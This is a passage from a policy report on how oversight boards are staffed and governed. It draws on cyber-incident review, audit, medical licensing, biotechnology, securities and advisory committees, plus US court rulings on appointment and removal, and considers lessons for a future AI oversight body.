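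The board's best-known review examined how Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 and read US officials' messages. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a security executive at Google, a direct competitor of Microsoft. According to Lawfare, she and a handful of others stepped aside, and 12 members carried out the review. They found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticised its security culture. CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* quotes them as blaming a "cascade" of avoidable errors by the company.

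Recusal worked here because Microsoft couldn't dismiss the findings as the work of a rival, and the board had enough other experts to produce a severe report. But the board lost one of the few people who had run security for a comparable service. A board with five members, or one in a field with only a handful of companies, might not manage without that expertise.

Recusal helps less when the board is choosing what to investigate. When President Biden created the board by order in 2021, he directed it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers also exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's products. The board reviewed a flaw in widely used free software instead. Nobody has shown that members' employers influenced the choice, but the suspicion is hard to dispel when part-time members come from the industry. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, outside experts called for a more independent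 board with full-time members, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board. That change would have removed most of the recusals, but a Google executive would presumably have had to leave the company to serve.

DHS dismissed all the members in January 2025, while they were still investigating a Chinese intrusion into US telephone networks that the industry calls Salt Typhoon. Lawfare later reported that the administration had not yet replaced them. In the dismissal memo, DHS wrote of ending "the misuse of resources" and invited members to reapply, according to TechTarget. The memo contained no accusation of a conflict of interest.

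### The audit regulator's two accountants

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has some of the strictest membership rules of any US oversight board. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of Enron and other frauds showed that the accounting profession had regulated itself poorly. It writes standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them.

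The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has five full-time members. Exactly two must be, or have been, certified public accountants. An accountant can chair the board only after five years away from practice. No member may take money from an audit firm, apart from fixed payments such as a pension. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through fees, so it doesn't rely on audit firms for its budget.

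PCAOB inspections seem to improve audits. Some countries long refused to let the board's inspectors in, which allowed the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) to compare foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The comparison doesn't show that the board's limit on accountant members made the inspections better.

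The board's record on punishment is weaker. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated in 2019 that inspectors had found 808 defective audits by the four largest US firms, while the board had brought only 18 enforcement cases against the firms or their staff. Inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These percentages overstate the rate across all audits because inspectors often choose riskier ones.

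The PCAOB's worst scandal involved its staff. In 2015 an inspector named Brian Sweet left for KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, and took confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Over the next two years, other PCAOB employees passed on more of the plans, including one who hoped for a job at KPMG. The firm had been doing badly in inspections, and its partners used the lists to recheck audits before inspectors saw them. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over the leak and over cheating by its staff on internal training exams.

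The two-seat limit couldn't have prevented this, because it applies only to the five board members and not to the organisation's hundreds of employees. Inspectors need to know how audits work, so the board hires many of them from audit firms, where they can later return for better pay. A waiting period for inspectors would have addressed the problem more directly, but it would also have made them harder to recruit. A body that tests frontier AI would probably hire its testers from a few developers too, so its conflict-of-interest rules would have to cover testers as well as board members.

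A limit like the PCAOB's would also be harder to write for AI, because AI researchers have no equivalent of the accounting licence that determines who counts towards the two seats. Legislators would have to specify how much company money, stock or computing time makes a professor count as a practitioner.

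## Public members

Legislators who limit the number of practitioners on a board often give the remaining seats to members of the public. No company can threaten a public member's salary or research grant. But their distance from the field also makes it harder for them to tell when the experts are wrong.

### What public members are for

Public members can raise harms that insiders neglect. An engineer on a self-driving vehicle board will probably think of collisions, while a wheelchair user may first ask whether the car can pick them up.

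Public members can also question assumptions that a profession takes for granted. They may ask why a company tested only in dry weather, or who decided that one failure in 10,000 trips was acceptable. They probably won't find an error in the data, but another engineer who reads the same company tests as the rest of the board probably won't either, and so adds little.

Public seats may also make a board more legitimate. According to *Public Members* (2002), an article in a journal for medical regulators, members who aren't physicians "undoubtedly enhance the credibility" of medical boards. The article quotes Esther Peterson, a presidential consumer adviser, who wrote in 1981 that a consumer representative should be committed to consumer rights and truly represent users' views. She was therefore describing an advocate more than a neutral outsider.

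If public members make a board more credible without changing its decisions, the benefit is doubtful, because people may then trust a board that hasn't earned it. *Privatizing Professional Licensing Boards* (1999), a study of legal and medical boards in Georgia, California and Massachusetts, similarly concludes that citizen members might make the boards more acceptable to the public, but that this "cosmetic change" would not necessarily protect the public interest.

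### Why they often have little influence

Many public members know little about the field. Wojcieszak (2021) found in *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards* that more than half of the public members on US state medical boards had no measurable medical experience or background, even in patient safety. States could require such a background, but many people who have it have worked in hospitals or alongside doctors, so the requirement would also make public members less independent of the profession.

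Licensed professions use this lack of knowledge as an argument against generalist boards. ARPL (2025), an alliance of such professions, criticised an unenacted bill that would have had a six-member generalist board review professional conduct cases. Lacking expertise, the board would have had to hire outside engineers, which would have delayed cases further. The alliance has an interest in keeping its members in charge, but the delay would still have been a drawback.

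Public members also hold few seats. Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, found that outsiders made up 22% of the average medical board between 1993 and 2003, and that no board had an outsider majority. Two outsiders on a board of nine or ten can ask questions and record their dissent, but they can't win a vote without persuading several doctors.

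Seats reserved for public members may be empty. A 1975 Wisconsin law requires public members on many licensing boards. According to the Badger Institute's *Wisconsin licensing boards are routinely in violation of law requiring public representation*, at least 27 boards and councils were breaking the law 44 years later, and 11 of them had no public members. The institute, a free-market think tank that favours looser licensing, also found from meeting minutes that appointed public members often didn't attend.

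Allensworth found the same problem in other states. Half the seats on North Dakota's physical therapy board belong to people without a licence, yet physical therapists were in the majority at five meetings in a row. On California's accountancy board, only public members seemed to miss meetings. Some laws also restrict what public members can vote on. The lay member of South Carolina's dental board, for example, can't vote on licensing exams, which determine who may compete with the existing dentists.

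A practising member can ask a professional association for a briefing, but a public member usually has to rely on the board's staff or on the colleagues they are supposed to question. A few organisations try to help, including the Citizen Advocacy Center, a US non-profit that has supported public members since 1987. LeBuhn, one of its co-founders, gave a webinar in 2016 on public members' training needs and how they could network with one another.

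The people public members are meant to check may also help choose them. Professional associations pick the pool of candidates for some licensing boards. The Pacific Legal Foundation argues that this makes it harder for the public and the state government to hold those boards accountable. An association can influence a board just by leaving out anyone who has criticised the profession.

### What the studies of licensing boards found

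Most of the statistical evidence on public members comes from US licensing boards, where practitioners usually hold the majority. Law and Hansen studied how often 65 medical boards (some states have a separate board for osteopathic physicians) disciplined doctors in 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003. They compared each board with itself over time so that lasting differences between states, such as a stricter medical culture, wouldn't distort the result.

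They found no statistically significant effect of outside members on discipline. The table converts their estimates into the effect of raising the outside share by ten percentage points, equivalent to replacing one doctor with an outsider on a ten-member board. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Actions per 1,000 doctors a year | Average | Estimated change | Range |
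|---|---|---|---|
| All disciplinary actions | 7.05 | +0.50 | −0.6 to +1.6 |
| Licences removed | 2.85 | +0.13 | −0.3 to +0.6 |
| Licences restricted | 2.24 | +0.10 | −0.3 to +0.5 |
| Other penalties, such as reprimands | 1.95 | +0.27 | −0.2 to +0.8 |

All four estimates are positive but too imprecise to show much. Replacing one doctor could plausibly reduce discipline by 8% or increase it by 22%. Law and Hansen conclude that board composition doesn't affect discipline, but their data don't support a claim that strong. The study also can't show what a public majority would do, since none of the boards had one.

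Other features of the boards had clearer effects. Boards that could discipline doctors without consulting another part of the state government took 1.66 more actions per 1,000 doctors, or about 24% more, although this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Boards with more members or more staff per doctor also disciplined more. A state that wants a stricter medical board may therefore gain more from hiring investigators than from adding a public member. But more discipline isn't always better, and the counts don't show whether the boards punished the right doctors.

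Dolan and Urban (1983), an earlier study that Law and Hansen discuss, reached the opposite conclusion about outsiders. It used data from 1960 to 1977 and found that boards with more non-physician participation disciplined doctors more often. It didn't account for lasting differences between boards, so the result may reflect that states that were already strict were also quicker to appoint outsiders. Law and Hansen write that they also find a significant positive effect on lesser penalties when they don't account for these differences, but the estimates they print, 1.72 and 1.87 with standard errors of 1.14 and 1.22, are not statistically significant.

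Both results could also be correct for their own period. In the mid-1960s, boards disciplined about 0.06% of doctors a year, and few people outside the profession paid attention. By the 1990s, malpractice suits, consumer groups, the press and insurers were all scrutinising doctors, so the profession had its own reasons to punish bad ones. If that explains the difference, public members add most to boards that get little other outside scrutiny.

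Results for public members are more favourable in studies of who gets into a profession. Across the 50 states between 1986 and 1993, medical boards with public members tended to have licensing requirements with an educational justification. Requirements with a weaker educational justification were more common where boards were more independent or medical associations gave more to political campaigns.

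This fits with Law and Hansen's results better than it first appears. Doctors benefit from removing a dangerous colleague who damages the profession's reputation, but they also benefit from needless requirements that keep out competitors. Their interests therefore conflict with the public's more over entry than over discipline. An independent board of doctors might be strict with bad doctors and also too strict with newcomers. Law and Hansen note that capture could still show up in entry rules.

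Evidence from beauty licensing is weaker but points in the same direction. The Center for the Study of Economic Liberty's *A Cosmetology Board Capture Index* (2020) reports that in the eight states where practitioners had the most control over cosmetology boards, getting a licence took 50 more days than the national average. The centre calls this evidence preliminary. A strong beauty industry lobby might well produce both a friendly board and a long training requirement, even if neither caused the other.

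In *Public Members on Occupational Licensing Boards*, Graddy and Nichol (1989) examined how public members affect the regulatory reforms that legislatures pass. A board can influence those reforms but doesn't vote on them. The studies therefore measured three different outcomes (discipline, entry requirements and legislation), and an effect on one is little evidence of an effect on the others.

Reviews of this research have not settled the question. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Occupational Regulation* (1999) cites studies in which public members made boards more responsive to the public. In *Health Licensing Boards and Governance Structure* (2003), Bonelli reviewed dozens of studies on how states organise their boards and found little quantitative research and no consensus. Some of the experts Bonelli cites suspected that staff and funding mattered more than structure,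 and Law and Hansen later found roughly the same.

### Two boards for new biology

Unlike licensing boards, which oversee established occupations, the US Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority had to deal with technologies whose risks were still unknown. The two bodies used outsiders in different ways.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974, after leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The committee advised NIH's director. Its first members were scientists, and they helped draft the 1976 guidelines, which told NIH-funded laboratories how to contain the organisms they made. Critics objected that the people who wanted to do the experiments were also writing the rules.

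NIH soon added a political scientist and an ethicist to the committee. In late 1978 Joseph Califano, the US health secretary, expanded it from 11 members to 25. He brought in more people from fields such as law, public health and the environment, though scientists kept the majority.

The rules became looser despite the new members. The revision that expanded the committee also relaxed the containment requirements, and NIH relaxed them again over the next few years as scientists became less worried about the hazards. In 1982 the committee considered making the guidelines voluntary but decided to keep them mandatory. Members from outside science may have contributed to that decision, but some scientists also wanted to keep the rules binding.

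The clearest change was in the questions the committee asked. In the 1980s researchers began planning to put new genes into patients, and the committee formed a working group on gene therapy under LeRoy Walters, the ethicist who had joined in the 1970s. In 1985 the group produced a list of points for researchers to address, which covered the choice of patients, consent and privacy as well as laboratory safety. The committee's membership may explain part of this change, since molecular biologists alone might have left the questions about patients to others. But the technology had also moved from bacteria to people, and a presidential commission had called for broader oversight in 1982.

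The UK gave lay members control of its fertility regulator from the start. In 1984 a government inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing authority for fertility treatment and embryo research, with a lay chair and substantial lay membership. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created this body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. It is an approving board, and clinics and laboratories need its licence to work with human embryos.

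The act bars three groups from serving as chair or deputy chair: current and former doctors, people who have kept or used eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, and people who have commissioned or funded such research. These groups must make up at least a third of the other members but less than half, so that the board has some expertise but they can't outvote everyone else. Because the definition includes past work, a retired fertility doctor can't take a lay seat. Ministers appoint the members, so clinics don't choose who oversees them.

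The authority gets technical advice from specialists and then makes its own decisions. Its scientific advisory committee includes outside experts, it sends research applications to peer reviewers, and it employs inspectors to visit clinics.

Its handling of mitochondrial donation shows how this works. The treatment uses part of a donor's egg to keep a mother from passing on a serious disease through her mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Starting in 2011, the authority asked a panel of scientists four times to review the evidence on safety and effectiveness. It also held a public consultation, and Parliament legalised the treatment in 2015. In late 2016 the panel recommended cautious use for patients with few other options. The authority agreed in December, but required clinics to apply separately for each patient.

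The scientists assessed the experimental evidence, and a board with a lay majority decided whether it was good enough for the clinic. This makes sense because how much risk is acceptable for the chance of a healthy child isn't a technical question. ARPL's complaint about delay has some merit here, since more than five years passed between the first review and the decision. But much of that time went on new experiments and changing the law, which a board of doctors would also have had to wait for.

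Lay members still depend heavily on the panel's scientists. If the scientists had all misread the evidence in the same way, the lay majority would probably have accepted the mistake. The arrangement also requires experts who can speak freely and see the relevant data, as researchers in a largely academic field often can.

### FINRA's public governors

FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, reserves half the seats on its board for public members. Some proposals for an AI regulator use FINRA as a model. FINRA lists 22 board seats, all filled, and calls the board's members governors.

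| Seat | Number | How FINRA fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Public governors | 11 | The board appoints them |
| Small firms (up to 150 registered staff) | 3 | Small firms elect them |
| Mid-size firms (151 to 499) | 1 | Mid-size firms elect the governor |
| Large firms (500 or more) | 3 | Large firms elect them |
| Stock exchange floor member | 1 | The board appoints the governor |
| Independent dealer or insurance affiliate | 1 | The board appoints the governor |
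| Investment company affiliate | 1 | The board appoints the governor |
| Chief executive | 1 | Sits by virtue of the job |

FINRA's board has ten industry seats, made up of seven for firms of different sizes and three specialist seats. *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors to outnumber industry governors. There are 11 public governors, but they aren't a majority of the whole board because the chief executive holds the remaining seat. In 2017 their lead over industry governors was three seats, 13 to ten.

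Oversight boards have often added public seats after scandals. Stoltmann and Edwards, in *FINRA Governance Review*, trace the practice to the Great Depression, when the New York Stock Exchange added three public members to a board of 30. FINRA's predecessor agreed to a non-industry majority after academics uncovered that its members had colluded to keep trading costs high.

FINRA's by-laws define a public governor as someone who isn't an industry governor or the chief executive and has no "material business relationship" with a broker, a dealer or a self-regulatory organisation. They don't define "material". The test also doesn't cover business with the rest of the finance industry, so someone who runs a hedge fund can qualify.

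Stoltmann and Edwards wrote their 2017 review for the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association (PIABA), whose members are lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers. They had significant concerns about five of the 13 public governors then serving and about one who had recently left. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Board Rife With Conflicts* (2017) reports this as six of the 13 "current and immediate past" governors, but the 13 don't include the governor who had left.

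One of the five was FINRA's chairman, William Heyman, who was also chief investment officer of the insurer Travelers. Heyman had joined the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry governor. The predecessor reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and as public in 2006, though he worked for Travelers throughout. Another public governor, Shelley Lazarus, was a director of Blackstone, an investment firm that owned brokerage firms FINRA regulated. She held about $1.3 million of Blackstone's shares and chaired the committee that nominates new FINRA governors.

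The review's best evidence comes from FINRA's own rules for arbitration panels, which settle disputes between investors and brokers. Those rules also treat people who work for hedge funds and investment advisers as non-public. According to Stoltmann and Edwards, the rules would have excluded Eileen Murray, co-chief executive of the hedge fund Bridgewater, and Randal Quarles, the governor who had recently left. FINRA therefore defined "public" more strictly for the people who decide individual disputes than for those who oversee the organisation.

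Some of Stoltmann and Edwards's other complaints are weaker. They object to governors who sit on many other boards, but being busy doesn't necessarily make a governor biased. They also show that several public governors had an interest in the industry, but not that it affected any FINRA vote or rule.

PIABA's members earn their living from claims against brokers and could benefit from rules that favour investors. In the review, PIABA also asks FINRA to seek nominations from it and suggests a lawyer who represents investors as a candidate. These interests are a good reason to be wary of its proposed replacements, but they don't change where the existing governors worked or what shares they owned.

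According to ThinkAdvisor, FINRA replied that it had a "robust appointment process" and was considering PIABA's earlier comments along with others. Its statement didn't address the individual governors. Outside checks had also been weak. Stoltmann and Edwards cite a 2012 GAO report in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, said it had periodically checked whether the board had the right mix of seats but had not examined conflicts of interest or recusals in FINRA's governance.

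In a later round of appointments, FINRA announced four new governors, three of them in public seats. The public governors are Rostin Behnam, who chaired the US regulator of futures markets until January 2025; Tim Carter, a former chief financial officer of Piper Sandler, an investment bank and securities firm; and Heather Traeger, the top lawyer at the pension fund for Texas teachers. The fourth, Dan Gallagher, holds an industry seat. He is a former SEC commissioner who now works for the brokerage Robinhood.

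Whether a person counts as public or industry depends heavily on their current job. Carter, a former finance chief of a securities firm, counts as public, while Gallagher, a former regulator, counts as industry. Under a rule like the UK fertility authority's, which also covers past work, neither Carter nor Moira Kilcoyne, a public governor who retired from Morgan Stanley, could have taken a public seat.

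With such a rule, FINRA would lose some people who know how brokerage firms work, although its ten industry governors already have that knowledge. FINRA doesn't list any of its 11 public governors as working for an investor protection group. Traeger comes closest to representing investors, but a pension fund with its own lawyers has different problems from someone who has lost their savings to a bad broker.

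## Legislators as members, and the power to appoint and remove

Legislators seldom know more about a new technology than public members do, but they can turn a board's advice into law. A senator who has spent a year on a self-driving vehicle committee can sponsor the bill it recommends and defend it to colleagues. The senator can also tell the other members early which clauses have no chance of passing. North Carolina's committee often lacked this help because its legislative seats were vacant for long periods.

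Voters can remove a legislator, but not a professor or a carmaker's lobbyist. In practice, few people will choose a state senator because of their work on an advisory committee. Accountability still has some value on questions with no technically correct answer, because an elected official then has to defend the choice.

Legislators also bring party loyalties to a board. If a committee splits along party lines, its report adds little to what the legislature already had. Lobbying is another problem, because conflict-of-interest rules for boards mostly cover salaries, shares and fees rather than campaign donations. A company that couldn't pay a professor on the board without forcing a recusal may still be able to donate to the campaign of a senator on the same board. Legislators also get most of their technical knowledge second-hand, often from the companies, as when Gatik helped to develop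 the Kansas law.

### Federal limits on legislators' seats

Legislators can generally sit on a board that only advises. The law is much stricter about boards with executive power, such as the power to make binding rules or sue people who break them. The US Constitution bars members of Congress from holding another federal office while they serve. It also lets only the president, the courts and the heads of departments appoint federal officers.

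In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court applied the appointment rule to the Federal Election Commission, which Congress had created to enforce limits on campaign money. The president, the Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore each chose two of the six voting members, and both chambers had to confirm all six. Although none of the six was a sitting legislator, the Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is an officer, and that congressional leaders can't appoint officers. With those members, the commission could not make rules or bring lawsuits. It could still gather and publish information, because Congress could have given that work to one of its own committees.

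The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) repeats this distinction, contrasting the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Advisory and investigating boards therefore have more freedom than approving boards in who sits on them and who chooses them. Testing boards could fall on either side, because a board's work looks informative if it only publishes test results, but it exercises executive power if a failed test keeps a product off the market.

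Congress tried a way round the limit with Washington's airports. In 1986 it agreed to lease National and Dulles airports to a regional authority that Virginia and the District of Columbia had set up. In return, the authority had to accept a review board of nine members of Congress, who could veto its main decisions, including its budget. On paper, the nine served as individuals who represented the airports' users, and the authority's own directors appointed them from lists that congressional leaders supplied. (Many members of Congress fly home from National, so they were indeed users.)

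The Supreme Court struck the review board down in 1991, by six votes to three, in a case that a group opposed to aircraft noise had brought against the Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority. The majority held that the board's veto was unconstitutional whether the power was executive or legislative. Agents of Congress can't hold executive power, and Congress can use legislative power only by passing a bill through both chambers and sending it to the president. Congress then replaced the veto with a power to make recommendations and delay decisions. A federal appeals court struck that down too in 1994, so calling a board advisory doesn't protect it if it can delay the decisions of the body it advises.

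Even a seat without a vote can be unlawful. After *Buckley*, Congress let the president nominate all six voting members of the election commission but kept two of its own officials, the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, as non-voting members. When the commission sued the National Rifle Association's political fund over a payment, the fund objected to the two officials' membership. The commission argued that they only informed and advised their colleagues. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the fund and threw out the case. The judges said that advice is itself a form of influence, and that Congress must have put the officials there for some purpose. The Supreme Court later dismissed the commission's appeal without ruling on the seats, because the commission had no authority to bring the appeal alone. The commission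 removed the two officials and continued to operate.

This view of non-voting seats is less reassuring than the one in the nine-member example. The appeals court worried about what a non-voting member does in the room before the vote, and Kwak's work on deference to status suggests that the worry is reasonable, especially when the member represents the people who set the board's budget.

### State limits

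The federal rules don't bind the states, whose courts apply their own constitutions. North Carolina is one of the strict states. Its legislature had added four legislators to the Environmental Management Commission, which issued pollution permits and made environmental rules. The state's supreme court removed them in *Wallace v. Bone* (1982), even though they were a minority of the commission. The court reasoned that a legislature can't create a body to carry out a law and then keep some control by seating legislators on it. Legislators also have four seats on the state's self-driving vehicle committee, but those seats don't raise this problem because the committee only advises.

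In *McCrory v. Berger* (2016), the same court went further and limited the legislature's power to appoint other people to executive boards. Legislative leaders had chosen most members of three environmental commissions, including one for coal ash. The court considered how much control the governor had through appointing, supervising and removing members, and decided it was too little.

Kansas treats legislators' membership as a question of degree. In a 1976 case about a finance council that included legislative leaders, its supreme court considered what kind of power the council had, how much control the legislators gained, the legislature's aim and how the arrangement worked in practice. The court struck down the council's control over the daily running of a state department but accepted that the branches could share some work. South Carolina's supreme court was more permissive a year later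 and let two legislators keep their seats on the board that ran much of the state's administration. A seat formula that is lawful in one state may therefore be unlawful in another. A legislator who chairs an advisory committee, as in Kansas, might have to leave if the committee gained the power to approve vehicles.

### Who picks the members

An appointment can have up to three steps: someone proposes names, an appointing authority picks from them, and a legislature confirms the choice. For the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Confirmation lets a second group of politicians object, but it also lets them leave a seat empty.

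Most federal advisory committees skip that step. The National Drinking Water Advisory Council, which advises the EPA, has 15 seats. According to the Federal Register (2026), five go to the general public, five to state and local agencies, and five to private groups with an interest in water supply. The seats are split more evenly than on any of the self-driving vehicle committees, but the head of the EPA picks all 15 members.

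Split appointment divides the power to fill seats among several authorities so that none can fill the board alone. In Kansas, the governor, legislative leaders and outside associations all pick members of the vehicle committee. California's vetoed AI bill, SB 1047, would have divided appointments to its board between the governor and the legislature. But members may act as delegates of whoever chose them, and voters can't easily tell whom to blame for a bad decision. Under *Buckley*, congressional leaders can't appoint members of a federal board that has executive power.

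Some laws let a trade or profession name its own members. North Carolina's dentists elected the six practising dentists on the board that drove out the teeth whiteners, so those members owed their seats to the people whose incomes they were protecting. The same method can help a weaker group, such as a union, which will probably choose someone who argues its case, whereas a governor who dislikes unions could fill a labour seat with someone who won't. The better rule depends on whether the group would otherwise dominate the board or go unheard on it. A compromise is to let the group submit a list and have an official choose from it, although the official has little real choice if the list is three people who think alike.

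### Whose views appointees share

Political scientists once thought that Congress could control agencies through their advisory committees. Lawmakers might "stack the deck" by giving seats to the interests a law was meant to benefit, and those members could raise the alarm if the agency strayed from it. Steven Balla and John Wright developed this idea in a 2000 book chapter and a 2001 article. Feinstein and Hemel (2020) explain in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* that the chapter set two conditions: a committee must contain competing interests, and its members must be able to see the agency's information. The agency has considerable control over both, since it usually picks the members and decides what to show them.

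Feinstein and Hemel tested whether committee members' views follow those of the president or Congress. They drew a random sample of 2,500 of the 334,248 people who served on federal advisory committees between 1997 and 2017, leaving out grant review panels. They used campaign donations to place more than 1,000 of the people sampled on a left-right scale. Members tended to lean left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones, and their views did not follow the current Congress or the one that had created the committee. This is strong evidence against the idea that Congress keeps control through committee seats, but it covers only people who donate to campaigns, who may be more partisan than other members.

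Agency heads also used committees more when they disagreed with their own career staff. Republican administrations were more likely to convene policy committees at agencies with liberal staff, such as the EPA, and Democratic ones at agencies with conservative staff, such as the Pentagon. An official who distrusts the agency's experts can appoint others, though these sometimes agree with the staff. In 2001 the EPA's first head under George W. Bush asked advisers to review a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which the agency's staff supported. The advisers agreed with the staff, and the EPA cut the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10.

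### Party-balance rules

More than half of the federal agencies run by a board or commission have a partisan-balance rule, which usually prevents one party from holding more than a bare majority of the seats. Critics long thought these rules were easy to evade, since a Democratic president could appoint a liberal Republican. According to a 1976 report for a Senate committee, presidents of both parties had failed to choose "bona fide, honest-to-God" members of the other party.

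In *Partisan Balance With Bite*, Feinstein and Hemel (2018) examined 578 appointees to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014, again using donations to estimate their views. Overall, appointees from the other party differed clearly from the president and from appointees of the president's own party. The difference was modest until the early 1990s and larger from the mid-1990s. Jimmy Carter often found moderate Republicans to appoint, and Ronald Reagan often found centrist or conservative Democrats, but the Republicans whom Bill Clinton and Barack Obama appointed were usually quite conservative.

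The explanation that fits the data better is that presidents ran out of liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats to appoint as each party became more uniform. Another possibility is that the Senate might insist on genuine members of the opposing party. In that case the rules should matter most when that party controls the Senate, but Feinstein and Hemel found no such pattern.

The rules therefore change who gets appointed, at least where party and outlook go together. Feinstein and Hemel note that they didn't test whether mixed boards make better decisions. A party-balance rule would also do little about the divisions that matter most on many technology boards, since a Republican and a Democrat who both work for carmakers would satisfy it.

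An effective balance rule can help a new president. Without one, a president might inherit a five-member board held entirely by the other party and need three vacancies to gain a majority. With a limit of three seats per party, the president starts with two allies and needs only one of the other three members to leave.

### Fixed terms and *Trump v. Slaughter*

A fixed term sets the date by which a member must leave or be reappointed, but it doesn't prevent earlier dismissal unless the law also restricts the reasons for it. Most outside members of federal advisory committees serve at pleasure, which means they can be dismissed at any time and for any reason. For boards with executive power, Congress often required cause for removal, typically "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court accepted this requirement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United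 States* (1935).

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president and be subject to dismissal by him. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, and the majority treated all three as executive powers.

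The decision formally covers only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar protections that now look precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court left open the limits of executive power, the position of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers whom an agency head appointed.

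The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is a partial exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, a case the Court decided the same day, one of the bank's governors kept her seat. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal without cause. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes it more narrowly, as a finding that the administration hadn't let her argue her case.

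The effect of *Slaughter* on an oversight board depends on what the board does. It changes little for ordinary advisory committees, whose members rarely had protection from removal. Congress probably can no longer protect the members of a federal board that approves products or makes binding rules. An investigating board has a better argument for protection, because of the passage in *Buckley* about informative powers, but few boards only investigate. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences. State boards remain under state law, so a legislature can still require a governor to show cause for removing a member if the state's constitution allows it.

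### How the power to dismiss overrides the mix

The BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* reports that when the Court let Slaughter's dismissal stand during the lawsuit, Justice Elena Kagan warned that the president could now "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence". The FTC's law allows no more than three of the five commissioners to come from one party, but doesn't require anyone to fill the other two seats. The commission therefore still complied with the balance rule after the dismissals, when it had two Republicans and no Democrats.

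Someone who can both dismiss and appoint members has even more control, because they could, for example, replace three sceptical professors with three agreeable ones and still meet the seat formula. As in the nine-member example, three members who always approve, whether company employees or hand-picked academics, would make the board far worse at catching unsafe systems.

In audit regulation, for example, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can have no more than two accountants, and its members can't take money from audit firms. These rules can keep audit firms from controlling the board, but they don't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints the members, from doing so. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that had let the SEC dismiss members only for cause. In 2021, soon after a change of president, the SEC removed the board's chairman and announced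 that it would seek candidates for all five seats.

Dismissal can also influence members who keep their seats. Elin Warn Betanzo, an engineer on the EPA's drinking water council, was one of thousands of people who signed a declaration against the Trump administration's environmental policies in 2025. The EPA barred her from the council's work that July while it investigated her "potential signature on a petition", and dismissed her in January 2026, according to *EPA ousts water council member who signed dissent letter* (Willson, 2026). The agency's email cited a decision to "reset membership" and didn't mention the declaration. Whatever the motive, the other members could see that a colleague had lost her seat after criticising the agency in public. If they then keep objections to themselves, officials may never need to dismiss anyone else, and the minutes won't show that members held back.

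Voting rules can limit this control. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. If a five-member board needs four votes for any decision and three members belong to the president's party, those three need at least one of the other two to agree. A president who dismissed the other two and left their seats empty would leave the board unable to act.

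That protects the minority only from a president who wants the board to act. A president who wants it to do nothing can use the same rule to shut it down. The Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members to make most important decisions, and no party can hold more than three seats. In 2025 one dismissal and two departures left it with three members, and it could no longer open investigations or issue rules. If a board meant to block unsafe products lost the ability to vote, it would stop every release if the law requires its approval, but none if companies can go ahead unless it objects.

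## Laws that require a balanced board

FACA requires a US advisory committee to be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view and in relation to its functions, even when an agency head can dismiss members and choose their replacements. The law also calls for safeguards against inappropriate influence on the committee's advice by the appointing authority or any special interest. An agency head who appointed a balanced committee might still violate this second requirement by hinting that members would keep their seats if they gave the advice the agency head wanted.

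FACA covers any "committee, board, commission, council, conference, panel, task force, or other similar group" that advises the president or a federal agency, according to IFLScience's *RFK Jr's Child Vaccine Policy Changes And Anti-Vaccine Advisory Panel Blocked*, but many groups fall outside the law. It exempts the CIA, the Federal Reserve, and groups made up entirely of federal employees. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a group of officials keeps this exemption even if outsiders join its discussions, as long as they have no vote or veto. The Supreme Court had already excluded the American Bar Association committee that rated candidates for judgeships, because the government neither created nor controlled it. The law also doesn't cover state committees, such as the one in Kansas, or boards that companies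 set up for themselves.

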